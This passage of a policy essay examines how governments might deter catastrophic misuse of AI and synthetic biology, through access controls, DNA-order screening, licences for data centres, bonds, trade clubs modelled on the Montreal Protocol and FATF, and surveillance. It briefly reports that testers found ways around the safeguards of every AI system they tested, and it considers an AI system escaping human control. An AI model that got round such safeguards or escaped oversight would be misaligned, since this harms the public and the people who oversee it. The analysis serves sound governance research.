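| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |

To cut the annual risk to 5 per cent by deterrence alone, governments would have to deter about 99.5 per cent of willing actors. Even then, the risk over ten years would be 39 per cent.

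These figures assume that the actors decide independently, but real attackers often copy one another, as hijackers did. Suppose nobody tries in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth each of the 1,000 actors has a 1 per cent chance of trying. The average is still one attempt a year, but the chance of any attempt in a given year is only 10 per cent, and a bad year has about ten attempts. The figures are also for attempts, not catastrophes. If only one attempt in ten would succeed, the 63 per cent chance of an attempt becomes a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe.

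Deterrence is worth more when harm grows with the number of violators. Bostrom imagines a much worse form of global warming, in which ordinary pollution could devastate civilisation. Governments could punish polluters afterwards, and it would not matter if a few escaped. Deterring 90 per cent of polluters would prevent about 90 per cent of the harm. The harm from fraud committed with AI also grows with the number of offenders. But one release could be enough to cause an engineered pandemic, so deterring 90 per cent of violators would still leave the 63 per cent chance in the table.

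Bostrom estimated that halving the residual might cut the risk from such a technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, a range of six factors of ten, each equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then reduces it by about three-tenths of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, or 5 per cent of the range. Deterring 90 per cent of them reduces it by a full factor of ten, or 17 per cent of the range.

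The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposed shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. By Bostrom's reasoning, a programme would have to reach nearly all of these people to remove most of the risk, but one that reached fewer could still prevent many smaller attacks.

### Keeping capabilities out of reach

Access controls are meant to reduce the number of capable actors by denying them access and obstructing those who keep trying. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how close many of these controls are to working. A "high" rating means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that the control needs significant further effort, and "low" that it lacks a working prototype. The three researchers work for MIRI and call their ratings preliminary.

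| Control | Actors it mainly obstructs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | States and companies training large models | High |
| Inspecting data centres | States and companies training large models | High |
| Securing model weights | Foreign intelligence services, hackers and dishonest staff | Medium |
| Giving only approved users access to a dangerous model | Criminals and lone attackers | High |
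| Models that run only on particular hardware | Anyone with stolen weights | Low |
| Models that users can't retrain for dangerous tasks | Anyone with downloaded or stolen weights | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Individuals working at home | Low |

The controls on large projects are mostly ready, but hardly any exist for people who have downloaded a model. The ratings also don't account for politics or enforcement. For example, tracking chip shipments needs no new technology, but smugglers still get chips into China.

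Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, are more pessimistic. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they say it seems impossible at the moment to stop people from getting dangerous knowledge from AI. Safeguards on models are brittle, open models are not far behind the best commercial ones, and the United States can't control what foreign developers release.

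Test results partly support relying on safeguards. In a 2025 report, the UK's AI Security Institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But for some biological requests, the time its experts needed to do this rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That much work won't stop a skilled and patient attacker, but it may stop someone with little skill, and it gives the provider more time to notice the attempt.

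Access limits also tend to weaken over time. Bostrom suggests that when a dangerous technique is new, only people in a certain type of laboratory may be able to use it, so screening job applicants there more closely could reduce the risk for a few years. If the number of capable actors starts at 50 and doubles every year, it passes 1,000 in a little over four years. Governments could use that time to prepare defences. Generous and colleagues mention a network to distribute countermeasures against chemical or biological weapons quickly, which would limit the harm from an attack if prevention fails. They add that governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

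Securing model weights works against a wider range of actors than threatening sanctions does, because it doesn't depend on the thief's motives. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked the most important ways to improve AI security. They put a national strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, and tamper-resistant hardware for protecting weights eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing and could profit if the paper's advice is followed.

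Generous and colleagues doubt that economic sanctions, legal liability or even force would influence an AI system that escaped human control, since it might not share the motives that make people fear punishment. A government's only options are to threaten the developers beforehand, so that they take more care, and to prepare teams to contain a system that escapes.

### Checking customers and DNA orders

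A would-be attacker often has to buy something from a business that could refuse to sell it. Governments can require such businesses to check their customers' identities. Banks have made these checks for decades, with mixed results. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked firms in more than 180 countries to set up shell companies for them. International standards call for such firms to establish who really owns a company. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identity documents, and in about a fifth they asked for none at all.

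Customer checks can also be expensive. In 2020 Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, estimated that rules against money laundering intercept less than 0.1 per cent of criminal money and cost businesses more than 100 times what governments recover. His figures leave out anyone whom the rules deterred, so they understate the benefit by an unknown amount.

Screening DNA orders is a narrower control. An attacker who used AI to design a virus would still have to make it, and many laboratories buy DNA from specialised companies. These companies can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and ask customers why they want the DNA. In a 2024 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that screening software had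 missed many toxins redesigned by AI. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

A 3 per cent gap in screening matters more if an attacker can keep trying, because 20 attempts give him a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one order through. Companies can reduce this risk considerably by reporting the orders they refuse. If each refusal then has a one in five chance of leading to his arrest, his chance of getting an order through before he is caught is only about 13 per cent, even with unlimited attempts.

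Screening need not cost legitimate customers much. Suppose a company flags 1 per cent of its orders and spends $100 of staff time on each flagged order. The cost averages $1 across all orders, although a delay of several days could inconvenience laboratories whose orders are flagged.

The larger problem is that screening may not cover every source of synthetic DNA. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that unregulated suppliers anywhere can become safe havens, so ideally every state would require screening. The article finds a legal basis for such a requirement in the Biological Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution, but predicts that states will struggle to agree on it. Laboratories can also buy machines to make DNA themselves. Bostrom would prefer to have a small number of closely monitored companies make it for them.

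### Duties on facilitators

A DNA company that ignores a suspicious order may be easier to deter than the customer who placed it, just as financiers may be easier to deter than the terrorist groups they fund. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the work on deterring terrorists, applies similar reasoning to computing power. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes licences for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Owners would have to account for their chips, report customers who train the most advanced models, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Owners who broke these rules could lose their licences.

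A heavy penalty can make facilitators too cautious. Suppose a data centre would earn $5,000 from a small research group but sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the group will misuse the chips and cost it a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $10,000, so the data centre turns away all such groups, though about 999 in 1,000 are harmless. Banks have turned away charities and firms that send migrants' money home for the same reason. Sparing any facilitator that made the required checks would largely solve this, but the checks would need to be hard enough that a dishonest business couldn't satisfy them just by filling in a form.

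Rules for facilitators work better when the violation is easy to see. Trager and colleagues would require a licence before anyone trains a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations. Training such a model without a licence would be an offence whatever the model could do, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above the same threshold altogether.

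### Bonds, insurance and rewards

A bond is money that an actor hands over in advance and loses if it breaks the rules. Suppose a start-up with only $20 million would gain $30 million by breaking a rule, and has a 25 per cent chance of being punished. Deterring it would take a penalty of at least $120 million, which it couldn't pay as a fine. A government could instead require a $120 million bond before the start-up may rent a large number of chips. The start-up's backers would have to put up the money, which would give them good reason to monitor its conduct.

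The bond also helps with assurance, because an obedient company gets its money back. But if the backers could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere, the bond costs them $6 million a year even when the company obeys, which may keep out careful small developers. Someone other than the company also has to hold the money. American law requires coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but regulators let some large companies rely on their own promise to pay. Three of the biggest then filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016.

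Compulsory insurance is cheaper for the company than a bond because many policyholders share the risk. International rules require large oil tankers to carry insurance against spills, and ports can turn away a tanker without an insurance certificate. Data centres could likewise refuse to rent large numbers of chips to an uninsured developer. Insurance and bonds both suit companies that want to stay in business. Neither would deter a developer that expects to gain a decisive advantage, unless the bond was enormous. A lone attacker with a downloaded model would never have to post a bond.

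Rewards work best on actors that would comply if they had the means. Threatening a country that lacks inspectors doesn't help it hire or train them. When the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, found safety problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped to fix them.

### A trade club for AI

Trager and colleagues would extend these ideas to whole countries. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify governments instead of individual companies, checking whether each government had adequate laws and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries advanced chips.

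Much of this is borrowed from aviation. ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines but can't punish governments that fall short. The US Federal Aviation Administration can, by barring those countries' airlines from the United States. The penalty falls on companies that can press their own government to improve safety, and it gives them a reason to do so.

A country's incentive to join a club that shuts non-members out of its markets depends on how much of the world market the club already covers. Suppose lax AI rules are worth $2 billion a year to a country, and losing the entire world market would cost it $5 billion a year. If its loss is proportional to the club's share of the market, the country gains by joining only once the club covers more than 40 per cent. Each new member makes joining more attractive to the next, but a founding group without any large markets might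 never reach that share.

Coalition members also have to keep their promises to restrict trade. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, Drezner (2000) tried to explain why sanctions by several countries had worked no better than sanctions by one. He concluded that informal coalitions tend to break down as members go back to trading, which gives the target a reason to wait. Cooperation did help when an international organisation supported it, mainly because the organisation reassured governments that others would keep their word and helped them resist pressure at home.

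As a stronger safeguard, Trager and colleagues propose certifying only countries that have written the trade restrictions into their own laws. Enforcement would then happen unless a government made a political effort to stop it. As with the American laws on nuclear tests, this makes the threat more credible but harder to adjust. They acknowledge that the stricter club would be harder to start, and that if one important market left, others might follow.

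Some evidence supports tying a treaty to trade. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed research on international treaties and found that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to achieve their aims. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* notes their conclusion that adding enforcement was the main way to improve a treaty's design. But trade treaties may succeed partly because their members gain directly from obeying. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has a reason to complain when another breaks its word. Trading partners suffer no such obvious loss when a government skips AI safety tests, so the certificate is meant to give them a direct interest in compliance.

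### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop importing these chemicals, and products containing CFCs such as refrigerators, from countries outside the treaty. They later agreed to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries. Outsiders that could show they met the limits were exempt, so the threat came with an assurance. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty covers.

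The trade measures probably deserve part of the credit. Writers on the treaty often cite South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, which joined in 1992. But the threat alone was apparently not enough for China and India, which joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for new equipment. Chemical companies had also begun to develop substitutes. AI has no equivalent substitute, because the systems a safety rule restricts may be the most profitable ones.

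The Montreal Protocol also had trouble with products that were made using CFCs but no longer contained them. Its members decided in 1993 that banning these products was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' proposed import ban would often face the same difficulty, because a customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Their proposed export ban on chips looks more practical, since chips are physical objects that suppliers can withhold.

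Cheating continued even after every country had joined the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Several years of illegal production set the ozone layer's recovery back only slightly, because the damage depends on the total amount released. A similar delay in discovering an AI project might be disastrous if that project could cause a catastrophe by itself.

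### Financial blacklists

Trager and colleagues' other model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 places as uncooperative, and all of them changed their laws enough to get off the list by 2006. In a 2019 study, the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on a later FATF list outlawed the financing of terrorism sooner than others, especially if they had strong ties to international markets. Banks and investors do much of the punishing. A 2021 paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that a place on FATF's milder "grey list" cut the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national income.

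Listing worked less well on countries with little to lose. Other sanctions had already cut off much of North Korea's and Iran's access to foreign banks, and both countries have stayed on the blacklist for years.

The laws that countries pass to escape a list can also achieve little. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, but that many did not use them effectively. It now assesses results as well as laws, and Trager and colleagues want the organisation they propose to do the same. For AI, inspectors could try to rent computing power for a fictitious unlicensed project. *Global Shell Games* describes a similar test, in which researchers tried to buy shell companies.

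In one study, firms in tax havens checked identities more often than firms in rich countries. The havens had faced years of pressure from blacklists that the rich countries had drawn up. This fits the view that the lists changed behaviour, and suggests that a club of countries may be lax about its own leading members.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Stopping every lone attacker could require watching everyone. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs look for suspicious behaviour, and officials investigate what the programs flag. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He argues that some technologies might be so dangerous that nothing less would protect civilisation, and that a government could not build the system in the few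 days after such a technology appeared. However, he does not recommend building it, and warns that such powers could help despots suppress rebellion.

Most AI controls are much less intrusive, though this depends on what governments monitor. A licence for data centres with more than 1,000 chips affects a few large businesses. But Barnett and colleagues also list tracking where important researchers live and work, and monitoring or restricting personal computers. They argue that controlling large projects early could make harsher measures unnecessary later. This seems right as long as dangerous models still require large projects. However, an agency set up to monitor data centres might use its powers for other purposes, just as some governments have used laws against terrorist financing to harass charities and critics.

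Limiting access also leaves more power with those who keep it. The table is based on the assumption that the 50 remaining actors would be no more likely to attempt a catastrophe than the other 950. If having few rivals tempted them to abuse their position and raised each one's chance of making an attempt from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one attempt would return to about 64 per cent. Licences can also protect large companies from new competitors. Outside audits and courts that can overrule the licensing authority would help with both problems, but they would have to apply to governments' own projects too.

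### Who would sanction the strongest states?

The certification that Trager and colleagues propose would cover only civilian AI. They think military arms control would take longer, and that experience with civilian rules could help with it. But a government could move a forbidden project into a military laboratory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that similar exemptions are common across the countries it studied.

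The strongest states also tend to control the organisations that would judge them. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the board of their proposed organisation for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, which might otherwise refuse to join. They acknowledge that the great powers have less in common on AI than they had on aviation or on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia when Ukraine asked.

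Other countries have some economic leverage over the United States. A single Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Together, these suppliers could seriously slow American AI development. But the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on American protection, so they are unlikely to threaten the United States.

Bostrom points out that one dominant superpower could in theory impose safety rules on everyone else. Nobody could then punish the superpower for breaking those rules. As long as no state is dominant, the United States and China can threaten each other's trade, and each could make its own restraint conditional on the other's. Courts, legislatures and voters can also restrain a powerful government from within, but only where they are independent of it and know what its laboratories are doing.
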